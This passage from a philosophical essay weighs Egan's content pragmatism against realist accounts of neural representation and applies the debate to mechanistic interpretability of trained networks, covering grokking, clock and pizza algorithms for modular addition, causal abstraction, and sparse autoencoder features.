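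Egan thinks each content is useful for a different explanation. A theorist might choose "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "frog food" to explain how snapping helps the frog survive, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how the prey-catching mechanism works. She thinks the three descriptions draw attention to different parts of one causal process. "Fly" emphasises what normally produces the state, while "frog food" emphasises what happens after the frog swallows. In her view, none of these contents causes the tongue to move.

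Marr doesn't seem to have seen the choice this way, since he said that frogs, strictly speaking, detect moving spots. Egan can agree that this description suits someone who wants to know how the frog's eye works, but she can't accept the "strictly speaking".

Egan also argues that a theory can't count any occurrence of a state as a misrepresentation unless it gives the state a determinate content. The electrode case is a counterexample, because the state is mistaken under all three contents. A theorist who can't choose between them can still say that the frog's brain has made an error in that case, but can't say whether the pellet causes one.

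### Neander's and Shea's accounts

Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea both hold that facts about the animal settle what its states represent, but they rely on different facts. According to Orlandi, Neander's 2017 book assigns a toad's prey-detecting state the content "moving wormlike stimulus" at a particular place and time, while Shea's 2018 book assigns it the content "nutritious flying object".

Neander holds that a perceptual state represents what natural selection gave the perceptual system the function of responding to. Toads snap at a strip of cardboard that moves lengthwise, as a worm does, and mostly ignore the same strip when it moves broadside. Their visual cells respond to shape and motion but cannot detect nutrition. So on Neander's account, the toad's perceptual state is accurate when the cardboard moves lengthwise, even though the toad gets nothing to eat.

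Shea calls it "stabilisation" when natural selection or learning preserves a behaviour because of what it achieves. On his account, a state represents the condition that it correlates with and that helped to cause this success. Egan objected in a review that far too many correlations are available, and that Shea could choose between them only by relying on someone's interests.

Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science – Replies*, answers with the example of a rat in a maze. The rat sees some food from location L, works out an efficient route and gets the food, and this reward strengthens the routine it used. While the rat was at L, one of its place cells was firing. (Place cells are cells in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot.) The firing correlates with at least three conditions:

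- the rat is at L;
- the rat is somewhere with a little black dot on the floor;
- the rat is somewhere from which certain landmarks appear at certain angles.

The route led to the food because the rat started from L. The dot could help explain the rat's success only if we added that places with a dot are likely to be L, and the same is true of the landmarks. Shea concludes that the cell represents L.

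Shea treats the frog in the same way. Frogs survived because they swallowed flies, and the flies' black colour did not help feed them. He compares this to a set of scales, where an object's mass rather than its volume tips the scales, even though bigger things tend to be heavier. He accepts that it may be unclear whether frogs survived because they swallowed flies or because they swallowed nutritious flying objects.

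An account of this kind also has to cover the many states that contribute to behaviour only indirectly. In one of Shea's cases, an animal learns to reach for a moving object. Some of its internal states correlate with the colours of surfaces and others with motion at particular points, and together they produce a state that correlates with the whole object's direction of motion. Only the direction matters to whether the reach succeeds, but the correlations with colour and local motion explain how the last state comes to correlate with direction. Shea adds that an animal usually uses an early visual signal for several purposes, which would make the signal's content more like "little black thing". For a real frog, his account might therefore come closer to Marr's description than the simplified example suggests.

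Shea answers the charge that his account depends on someone's interests well. Biologists can investigate what fed the frog's ancestors, and the answer doesn't depend on what they want to explain. His reply is less successful against Neander, who could accept everything he says about survival and still maintain that content depends on what the cells respond to. Egan would say that both have described real relations between the frog and its prey, and that only a theorist's purpose can make one of those relations "the" content.

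Egan also objected that correlations explain behaviour well enough without content. Shea answers that correlations may explain how an animal reliably produces an outcome, but not why that outcome counts as a success. For example, a laboratory frog may swallow pellets very reliably without this counting as a success. Egan could respond by adding facts about what feeds frogs to her ecological component. She and Shea would then agree on these facts about the frog and disagree only about whether they give its states content.

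### From several contents to a gloss

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, reconstructs Egan's argument that content is only a gloss. Content explains something only if it belongs to the theory proper, and it belongs there only if two conditions hold. The theory must individuate states partly by their contents, and a natural relation must determine those contents independently of anyone's purposes. Egan denies that either condition holds. The frog example supports her denial of the second, because the natural relations that philosophers have proposed seem compatible with several contents.

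Orlandi finds this unpersuasive. We can't say exactly what the toad's neurons represent, but it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that our interests decide what they represent. Orlandi also points out that some attributions are plainly worse than others, given how the mechanism works and where the animal lives.

The table shows how a realist could develop this objection. On all three contents, the state is correct when a healthy fly passes and mistaken when an electrode triggers it. The realist can treat these verdicts as facts and say that there is no fact about whether the state is correct in the pellet case, just as there may be no fact about exactly where a mountain ends. This leaves many cases undecided, and a scientist who studies how frogs respond to pellets may find it unhelpful. But it gives the state an imprecise content without mentioning anyone's purposes.

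A realist could instead say that the state stands in more than one representational relation. The population of Paris is about two million within the city limits and more than ten million including the suburbs. A planner's purposes determine which figure to use, but both are facts. Similarly, the frog's state might represent one thing in Neander's sense and another in Shea's. Egan would welcome the role this gives to purposes, but that role doesn't make either content a gloss.

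Egan also appeals to a problem from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Wherever there is a fly, there is also an undetached part of a fly, and a frog that swallows one swallows the other, so no fact about feeding distinguishes the two. Egan says that theorists choose "fly" because they write in ordinary language, which has a word for flies. But this doesn't show that content is any less factual than the rest of the theory, because "neuron" raises the same problem. Wherever there is a neuron, there is also an undetached part of a neuron, yet Egan doesn't conclude that neurons belong in a gloss.

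Coelho Mollo (2017) defends pragmatism in *Content Pragmatism Defended*, but he accepts some of this criticism. He agrees with Neander that realism is compatible with scientists' attributing different contents for different purposes, since one of those contents might still be the right one. A pragmatist has to make the stronger claim that there are no facts about content apart from what people attribute. He also agrees with William Ramsey that Egan gets little support from the point that the same filter could serve hearing, because a mechanism can have a fairly definite content in one animal even if it would represent something else in another. Heemskerk adds that the function might change too, because cells moved to another part of the brain can adapt to their new inputs.

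Coelho Mollo relies mainly on what Neander calls the "argument from despair". Philosophers have spent about forty years looking for a natural relation that determines content, with little success, and he thinks naturalistic accounts of computation have better prospects. He takes this as a reason to keep content out of the theory for now, but admits that pragmatism would lose most of its motivation if someone found such a relation. The argument is a reasonable motive for caution but a poor reason to believe that there are no facts about content. Relying on it also makes the pragmatist's position depend on whether accounts like Shea's succeed.

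Heemskerk thinks neuroscience already provides a case that meets both of Egan's conditions: Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of how cells in monkeys' brains encode faces. Egan might say that a scientist chooses the content "face" over "two dots above a curved line" because readers will find it more natural. Heemskerk argues that what the system can discriminate and decode limits the choice, so the content does not depend on how a scientist wants to present the research. Egan could reply that these limits are facts about which differences the cells respond to and how later stages use their signals, and that her theory already has room for such facts. But this reply leaves her less reason to say that scientists choose the content to suit their purposes.

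### Whether the position is stable

Ramsey (2021) argues in *Defending Representation Realism* that deflationary accounts of representation either misdescribe scientific practice or turn into realism or eliminativism. In *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander similarly doubts that content pragmatism is a genuine alternative to the older positions.

If scientists could one day do without the gloss, the position would only postpone eliminativism. Coelho Mollo replies that they will always need it, because however much they learn about the brain, they will still have to connect their results to questions about vision and navigation. People ask those questions in terms of what an animal perceives or knows.

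Neander also worries that a scientist's purposes are themselves about things. If the frog's state has its content because of what a scientist wants to explain, the content of that desire needs explaining too. Coelho Mollo answers that Egan's account covers only the states of subsystems such as early vision, so a different theory could explain desires and beliefs. That answer is harder to give since Egan's 2025 book, where she says that all attributions of content to mental states, including everyday attributions of belief, have a pragmatic motivation. She can still describe a scientist's purposes as causes of what the scientist writes. But if the content of those purposes also depends on a gloss, it depends on someone's further purposes, and the content of those needs explaining as well.

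### Finding the vehicles

In January 2026 the Brains Blog published several philosophers' comments on Egan's book, with her replies. Mace and Roskies objected that she can't be both a realist about vehicles and a pragmatist about content, because neuroscientists find vehicles by assigning contents.

Mace and Roskies describe a process of repeated adjustment. An experimenter looks for a neural signal that correlates with some variable, such as the appearance of a cue or a feature of a stimulus, and provisionally takes the signal to represent it. Further results may change the experimenter's view of what the signal is, as well as what it represents. For example, the experimenter may decide that the timing of a cell's impulses matters rather than their rate, or that the signal is the activity of a whole population rather than of one cell. They think it "just a verbal maneuver" to exclude content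 from the theory when so much of the research depends on it.

Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that the experimental variables are objective facts that help to determine content, not contents themselves, and that the relation between a neural signal and such a variable belongs to the theory. She accepts that a provisional content can help scientists discover a vehicle, but says it doesn't follow that the vehicle has that content essentially. For example, a visual scientist might suppose that certain cells represent edges, find out exactly what the cells respond to, and then revise the description.

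The distinction between discovering something and explaining it is sound. In 1854 the physician John Snow traced a cholera outbreak to a water pump, partly by looking at where the victims had lived, but their addresses play no part in explaining how the bacterium makes people ill. Egan gives a similar answer to William Bechtel, who had argued from the history of research on place cells that neuroscientists aim to find out what cells represent. She says the neuroscientists' achievement was to learn which conditions make the cells fire and how the firing affects behaviour.

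Mace and Roskies make a stronger point about the finished theory. Suppose a cell's firing rate correlates with the direction of a moving object, while the timing of its impulses correlates with the object's speed. Both patterns are real, and a theorist has to decide which one is the vehicle in an explanation of how the animal reaches for the object, because the correlations alone don't determine this. Egan would look for the pattern that affects the muscles in the right way, but she can do so only after choosing reaching as the ability to explain. She accepts, in a comment on her précis, that explanatory relevance is partly pragmatic.

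Scientists in every field choose their questions, and choosing to ask about reaching doesn't make the vehicles less real, because the answer still depends on the brain. But the same seems true of content on Egan's own account. Once a theorist asks how the frog's prey-catching mechanism works, the facts favour "small dark moving thing" over "fly". If purposes play the same part in both cases, Egan needs some other reason to be a realist about vehicles but not contents. Her best reason is that vehicles have effects in the brain whatever anyone says about them, whereas she thinks contents have none. So the dispute again depends on whether content can be causally relevant, and Rescorla and Shagrir disagree with her about that.

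Mace and Roskies expect Egan's view to collapse into either realism about content or pragmatism about both content and vehicles. They cite the philosopher Rosa Cao as a pragmatist about both. On this kind of pragmatism, a scientist's purposes help determine which pattern of activity counts as a representation, as well as what it represents.

### What science leaves out

In *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, also part of the Brains Blog exchange, Chirimuuta shares Egan's doubts about reducing content to natural relations. Her objection concerns what follows for ordinary talk of meaning. She uses two distinctions from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. One is between the scientific picture of the world and the "manifest image", the picture people have of themselves in ordinary life. The other is between the "space of causes" and the "space of reasons", where people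 justify what they think and do.

Egan writes that if scientists explain our cognitive abilities naturalistically, their account will eventually no longer use notions such as representation and content. Chirimuuta replies that scientists allow only causes into their explanations from the start, so the absence of meaning from a finished theory would not show that meaning is any less real than causation.

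In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan says that we don't have to choose between the two pictures. She rejects a philosophical mixture of them, in which theories that explain our cognitive abilities must describe those abilities as irreducibly representational. She also doubts that people can always separate reasons from causes in practice, since they attribute beliefs both to predict what someone will do and to judge whether it is rational.

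Chirimuuta is right that the contents of a science don't settle what exists outside it. Her argument defends the view that a person who believes it is raining has a belief about rain. It gives much less support to the claim that cells in the early visual system represent edges, because those cells aren't expected to justify anything. A reader could accept her whole argument and still agree with Egan about what belongs at Marr's computational level.

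### How researchers use the word

Both sides appeal to what scientists say, usually by quoting a few well-chosen theories. Favela and Machery (2023) collected more systematic evidence with a survey, reported in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*. They emailed 14,338 invitations, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised on blogs, mailing lists and social media. They received 736 complete responses and, after exclusions, analysed those of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers.

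Each participant read four short descriptions of experiments in which a brain responded to pictures, mostly of faces. For each one, they rated six statements about the response from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three used intentional terms, saying that the activity represents the stimulus, is about it, or identifies it. Two used the causal terms "responds to" and "processes", and the sixth used "carries information about". In the first three experiments, different participants read different versions.

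| Experiment | Result for neuroscientists and psychologists |
|---|---|
| A single neuron, or a whole brain area, responds to faces | The difference had almost no effect on their answers |
| An area responds only to faces, or also to houses | Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when it responded only to faces; the effect on neuroscientists was not significant |
| An area merely responds to faces, or also belongs to a wider network | No evidence that the network made them more willing to say "represents" |
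| An area that responds to faces responds once to a house | They tended to deny that it misrepresented the house |

Neuroscientists and psychologists generally accepted the causal descriptions and the one about information. In the first experiment, their average answer for the intentional descriptions was "neither agree nor disagree", and their answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting between strong agreement and strong disagreement. Yet a very large majority in each discipline said yes when asked whether cognition involves representations.

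Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is imprecise and that scientists may need to reform or abandon it. They also suspect that researchers don't separate representations from natural signs, such as tree rings, which can't misrepresent anything. In a discussion hosted by Middlebrooks (2025) in *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?*, they considered whether an imprecise word might help researchers in different fields talk to one another, as "gene" has perhaps done in biology. Favela said he would still rather drop "representation" altogether.

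The results give Egan some support. Critics such as Bechtel say that neuroscientists are committed to finding out what brain states represent, but these neuroscientists were more comfortable saying what brain areas respond to. However, the last experiment also raises a problem for her. She thinks scientists attribute content partly so that they can call some runs of a process mistaken, and the neuroscientists were reluctant to do so here. The description may explain their reluctance, since a single stray response to a house is weak evidence of an error when there is no sign that anybody mistook the house for a face.

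The survey can't show whether brain states have contents, because people can be unsure how to apply a word to something real. It is also limited as evidence about usage, because the participants volunteered and nearly nine in ten of the neuroscientists and psychologists were in the United States. Participants might also have answered neutrally because the description was too short to judge. The experiments involved a stimulus and a response, with no function for the brain to compute and no account of why computing it would help. Someone who hesitated over them might not hesitate over a developed theory like Marr's.

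Richmond (2023), in *Commentary: Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, objects that a concept can be useful to scientists even if they don't use it to classify things. Engineers model traffic with the mathematics of fluids, but a survey asking them whether traffic is a fluid would reveal little about how the comparison helps them. Richmond suggests testing what researchers can do with a representational description, for example which predictions it helps them make. Such a test would bear on Egan's view more directly than a survey would, since she says content is useful and lists its uses.

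Cao also doubts that the survey captured the ways scientists confidently use the word. In the discussion with Middlebrooks, she said that neuroscientists should be free to call neural activity a representation even when it has little to do with mental representation. She objects to researchers who move between the two senses and then claim to have explained something. Finding cells that fire when a face appears would not by itself explain how a person can think about an absent friend.

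## Stating which function a trained network computes

Neuroscientists can record only a small part of a brain at a time, but researchers studying an artificial neural network can read and change every number in it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, therefore use such networks to ask what would remain to be explained if we had complete access to a brain. A network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the weights that determine how strongly one unit affects another. Researchers with full access to the weights still disagree about what networks compute, and parts of this disagreement closely resemble the one about Marr.

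### Three functions for one network

A network's weights determine its output for every input, so in one sense there is no doubt about which function it computes, but listing that function explains little. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113, which means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder (so 100 + 20 gives 7). The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and scores each of the 113 possible answers, and the one with the highest score counts as its answer. A full list of its outputs would contain more than 1.4 million scores, covering 12,769 pairs of numbers.

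The network's training target can be stated in a few words, but a training target doesn't show what a network has learned. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. At first it answered the training pairs correctly and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. The target never changed, but addition explains the network's answers only after the rise. Before that, it is more accurate to say the network had memorised the training pairs.

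Researchers usually want a compact function that explains why a network succeeds where it does. By the end of this experiment, that function was the same as the target, but the two can differ. If the experimenters had trained the network only on pairs whose sum is below 113, it might have learned to answer 112 for every sum above 112. Addition capped at 112 would then explain its answers, even though the experimenters wanted it to compute remainders.

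Egan's function-theoretic explanations specify a compact function of this sort. Researchers can use the pairs left out of training to test whether the function predicts the network's answers to new inputs.

### Clocks and pizzas

We can know that the network adds without knowing how. Nanda and colleagues concluded that it places the numbers on circles and adds their angles, a procedure later called the clock. On a clock face, each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Adding these gives 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or one o'clock, three hours after ten.

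Now take a circle with 113 places, on which each number sits *k* places on from the one before. For inputs *a* and *b*, this circle gives a candidate answer *c* the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

The right answer scores 1, the highest possible value, but with *k* = 1 the next number up scores almost as much. The main network combined five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up about −2.

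Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of these five waves accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and described a different procedure, which they called the pizza. It finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. For 10 and 3 on a clock face, this point lies at 15 degrees. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its halfway point on the same line through the centre, at either 15 or 195 degrees, and doubling either angle gives the direction of one o'clock. The procedure fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have the same halfway point as 2 and 8, the centre, though the sums are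 8 and 10. Networks compensate for such failures by combining several circles.

In the pizza formula, a circle's score also includes the factor |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|, so it depends on how far apart the two inputs are. Zhong and colleagues tested this on a transformer in which they had held attention constant, so that it could not adjust how much each input counts as it normally does. On each of three circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%. A standard transformer's scores depended much less on the distance between inputs, and they classed it as a clock. Both networks answered every pair correctly.

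Later work has largely removed this contrast. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one abstract procedure, which they relate to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets one recover a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of numbers, and the groups together identify a single number.

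Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then examined two of the networks that Zhong's group had released, one classed as using the clock algorithm and one the pizza algorithm. Both contained the disc of halfway points that was thought to be unique to the pizza. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, have since given a full account of two-layer networks, in which single neurons produce noisy signals and something like a majority vote cancels the noise.

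Nobody involved in these revisions withdrew the claim that the networks add. Marr and Poggio had likewise kept their computational theory of stereo vision when they gave up their first algorithm. The network case supports Marr's separation of the function from the procedure. It also fits Egan's view, but it is not evidence against Burge or Rescorla, who can accept the separation and still disagree with her about what the computational level contains.

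Whether two networks share a procedure also depends on how detailed the description is. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract procedure to a standard method for searching a graph, which two programmers might build differently, one with a linked list and the other with a queue.

### Why call it addition?

The function a device computes depends on interpretation too. A device that adds modulo 4 also multiplies modulo 5 if we read its symbols 0, 1, 2 and 3 as the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3.

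| Addition modulo 4 | The same step as multiplication modulo 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 × 4 = 3 |
| 2 + 2 = 0 | 4 × 4 = 1 |
| 3 + 3 = 2 | 3 × 3 = 4 |
| 0 + 3 = 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 |

The new numbers are the remainders when the powers of 2 from 2⁰ to 2³ are divided by 5. Multiplying the numbers adds their exponents, as on a slide rule, but here the exponents start again after every four steps because 2⁴ is 16, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.

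Nanda and colleagues' network can be reinterpreted in the same way. If each number *n* stands for the remainder of 4ⁿ on division by 227, the network multiplies modulo 227. For example, 112 + 2 = 1 modulo 113 becomes 57 × 16 = 4 modulo 227. Multiplication fits all 12,769 input pairs as well as addition does.

The fact that the experimenters trained the network on sums doesn't establish that it adds, because the training data consisted only of symbols. An experimenter who multiplied the powers of 4 and then gave each result a code number from 0 to 112 could have produced the same file. The form of the symbols doesn't help either, because each was a list of 113 entries with a single 1 and the rest zeros, and nothing in these lists places the symbol for 2 next to the symbol for 3.

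Looking inside the network doesn't settle which function it computes either. The circles fit both addition and multiplication, since rotating by one angle and then another corresponds to multiplying two complex numbers, and Nanda and colleagues named their procedure "Fourier multiplication". Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained networks on both operations. They argue that a network begins to answer unseen pairs correctly once it has learned the symmetries of its task. For addition these are commutativity and associativity, which multiplication also has.

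Egan has a good reply here, which is that the network can be described neutrally as combining the elements of a cyclic group with 113 members. Mathematicians understand this structure thoroughly, and the description explains the network's success on unseen pairs just as well as "addition" does. She could not give this kind of reply about the nine-row table for Shagrir's two-gate device.

Like Facchin's gate, the network counts against her claim that each state has its particular number essentially. Even if we call the operation addition, we can read every *n* as 2*n*. Then 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 2 + 4 = 6, and the network still adds.

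Someone who thinks that content selects the function can point to the people who use the network. If they use it to work out on which day of a 113-day cycle a job will finish, addition, unlike multiplication modulo 227, explains why its answers are useful. Marr put this kind of reason in the "why" part of the computational level. But the reason comes from the users and their calendar. A network that nobody uses has no surroundings that could supply one, so the neutral description seems to leave nothing out.

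### How many explanations fit one network

Suppose everyone agrees on the labels, and therefore on the function. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks, then single out one explanation of how a network computes that function. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute exclusive-or, which can be built from simpler gates in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

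The researchers tried two common ways of finding an explanation. In one, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers when run by themselves, and interpreted the units as logic gates. They found 85 circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each. In the other, they started with an algorithm and looked for units that respond to interventions as the algorithm's steps would. Using only two algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, some for each. Altogether, the network had more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

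When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number but still left more than one.

Shagrir's argument begins from the premise that one physical system can implement several formal structures. These results support that premise with trained networks rather than circuits designed by a philosopher. But they don't support his further claim about content, because the network computes exclusive-or under every rival explanation, and the explanations differ over the steps and where they take place. The researchers also deliberately ignored explanations that differ only by swapping 0 and 1, so their count leaves out the kind of indeterminacy found in the AND/OR gate.

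The count may exaggerate the difficulty, because a part of a network that could perform the task alone isn't necessarily one that the whole network relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards that would require an explanation to account for what it leaves out, but they doubt that simplicity alone is enough to select one explanation.

Later studies have found the problem beyond toy networks, in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits that differ in structure but are interchangeable in function, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. It finds that alternative explanations are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

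Méloux and colleagues point out that having many explanations may do no harm if people want them only for prediction and control. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take a more realist view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how faithfully an explanation fits a network is well defined. Both positions could be right, because several explanations may fit a network equally well even when fit is well defined.

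### Causal abstraction

Many of these disputes turn on which mappings between a network and an algorithm a theorist may use. Morton's definition of computing required a mechanism and a function to agree under an interpretation. Causal abstraction, the theory that Geiger and colleagues use, also requires agreement when someone interferes with the process. Let L be the network, H the algorithm, and *i* an intervention on the network. A mapping τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates the interventions. For every intervention that ω covers,

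τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

The main example is a task in which a subject sees two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. Suppose a network receives a matching left pair and a non-matching right pair, and correctly answers "no". An experimenter then runs the network on another input, in which the right pair matches, and copies only the activity thought to record that match into the first run. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer to the first input should change to "yes".

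In earlier work on a trained network, Geiger and others had found no separate groups of units that passed this test. They succeeded after rotating the network's activity, which let each step of the algorithm correspond to a direction in the activity of many units. This raises the question of how far a theorist may redescribe the activity before looking for the algorithm in it.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the redescription, the test excludes almost nothing. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

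- there are at most countably many inputs;
- different inputs always produce different activity in every layer;
- some activity in each layer can produce each possible output;
- the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit;
- the network already solves the task.

Given these assumptions, any algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly under some mapping. This result depends largely on the second assumption, because if a layer's activity still distinguishes all the inputs, a flexible enough mapping can extract from it whatever the algorithm is supposed to have computed by that stage.

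This is a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's argument that almost anything implements almost any program. Many philosophers had hoped to block that argument by requiring the mapping to respect causes and to hold under interventions, but the mappings in the theorem do both. However, the theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so every algorithm it covers gives the same outputs as the network. It therefore casts doubt on claims about which procedure the network uses, but not on claims about which function it computes. An opponent of Egan can't use it to show that the network computes no definite function once the labels are fixed.

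The experiments by Sutter and colleagues went beyond the theorem, because some of their networks couldn't do the task at all. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a pen to", where the right answer is "Anna". With a complicated mapping, an algorithm for this task passed the intervention test perfectly on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. It is more plausible that the mapping had learned to do the task than that an untrained model follows the algorithm. A mapping trained on one set of names did poorly when tested on another.

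Mappings restricted to rotations and similar linear operations followed the model's progress more closely, matching the algorithm well only as the model learned. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think that networks encode information linearly, but admit they can't formally justify the inference.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their account of implementation, which they state relative to a class of permitted mappings. But they hold that a claim of implementation can be true without being a good explanation. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, she should also manage with up and down arrows, provided she can tell them apart. An algorithm that explains her competence should predict such successes, but a contrived mapping fitted to the original examples gives no reason to expect them. They cite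 work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear mappings to predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task.

This makes the choice of mapping depend on what someone wants to explain, and Egan's critics say much the same about her account of computation. But whether a proposed algorithm predicts a network's behaviour on new inputs is a matter of fact, and Egan could test for this without mentioning what any state represents.

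Restricting the mappings to linear ones helps less than it first seemed. According to *Parasite Features* (2026), even linear mappings can link causally unrelated features of a network in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states that perfect agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

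Geiger and colleagues mention that the candidates could also be narrowed by requiring the mapping to respect an independent account of what the states represent. They associate this idea with Shagrir and Rescorla but don't rely on it. In their own account, they take the contents of a system's inputs and outputs as given and address only the states in between. Their account therefore can't determine whether Nanda's network adds or multiplies, since the internal process is the same on both readings, which differ only in what the inputs and outputs represent.

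Representational content becomes relevant again when a network makes a mistake. Suppose a network that compares pairs answers correctly for every pair but one. An algorithm with this exception built in matches the network perfectly, while the simple algorithm matches it slightly less well. If the network follows the algorithm with the exception, its odd answer isn't a malfunction, because that algorithm produces the same answer. A theorist who says that the network misrepresented the pair has to prefer the simple algorithm, despite its worse fit. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simple algorithm may predict more, or that a larger system may treat the odd answer as an error and correct it. Egan can accept either reason for choosing the function, but would leave the word "misrepresented" to the gloss. Burge and Rescorla would answer that the theory has to explain the mistake.

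## Whether labels for a model's internal features state facts

Researchers also label what happens inside a network. They say that a direction in a language model's activations represents the Golden Gate Bridge, the Chinese language or a falsehood. Like Marr's word "edge", these labels might belong to a theory of the model or to a gloss on it.

### How researchers find and name a feature

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word in the text. A direction is a fixed pattern of change across the list, such as an increase in the first number and a decrease in the fifth.

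Researchers who already have a property in mind can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from a model's activations. To find a direction for grammatical number, they can run the model on sentences with singular and plural subjects, fit the probe to the activations from some of the sentences, and test it on the rest. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, and its weights define the direction.

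A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a property in advance. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each list of activations from only a few of them. In simplified form, the training loss that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* is

‖x − x̂‖² + λS.

Here x is the original list, x̂ is the rebuilt one, S is a penalty for using many directions at once, and λ is the weight of that penalty. Researchers call each entry in the dictionary a feature.

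The features come without names, and there can be millions of them, so researchers usually have another language model label them. As Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) describe in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, the second model reads passages that activate a feature, writes a short description, and uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. More accurate predictions give the description a higher score.

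Researchers can then test a label by intervening. Steering adds some amount of the direction to the activations, and ablation removes the part of the activations that lies along it. If a model had only two activations, 3 and 4, and the direction pointed along the first, steering by 2 would give 5 and 4, while ablation would give 0 and 4. Ronge and his co-authors cite an example in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic set a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum. The model's advice on getting to a nearby grocery store changed from walking to walking across the bridge.

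### What researchers may mean by a label

When researchers label a direction in a model's activation space "plural subject", they may mean that activity along it correlates with plural subjects, that the model uses this activity as information about the subject's number, or that the activity can misrepresent the number. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, treats these as three criteria for representation, which she calls information, use and misrepresentation. She proposes a test for each and offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a definition.

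A successful probe shows that a model's activations carry information about what the probe predicts. If half the sentences have plural subjects, someone who hasn't seen the activations has one bit of uncertainty about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. If the probe's average loss on new sentences is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about number. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a concept of representation that has only this weak requirement, that the activations carry information. Under that concept, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.

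To explain use, Harding imagines the language model BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" with "waves" rather than "wave". An experimenter removes the information about grammatical number from the activations and leaves the rest unchanged. If BERT was using that information, it should now assign about equal probability to "waves" and "wave". If BERT instead changes the tense but keeps the singular, the experimenter has probably disturbed something else.

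A null result from ablation is harder to interpret than a positive one. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour that the researchers knew it was tied to, partly because other features carried the same signal.

In Harding's example of misrepresentation, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher changes the activations so that suitable probes classify the word as a noun, while leaving other information unchanged. If BERT's confidence that the sentence is grammatical then increases, Harding counts the original state as a misrepresentation.

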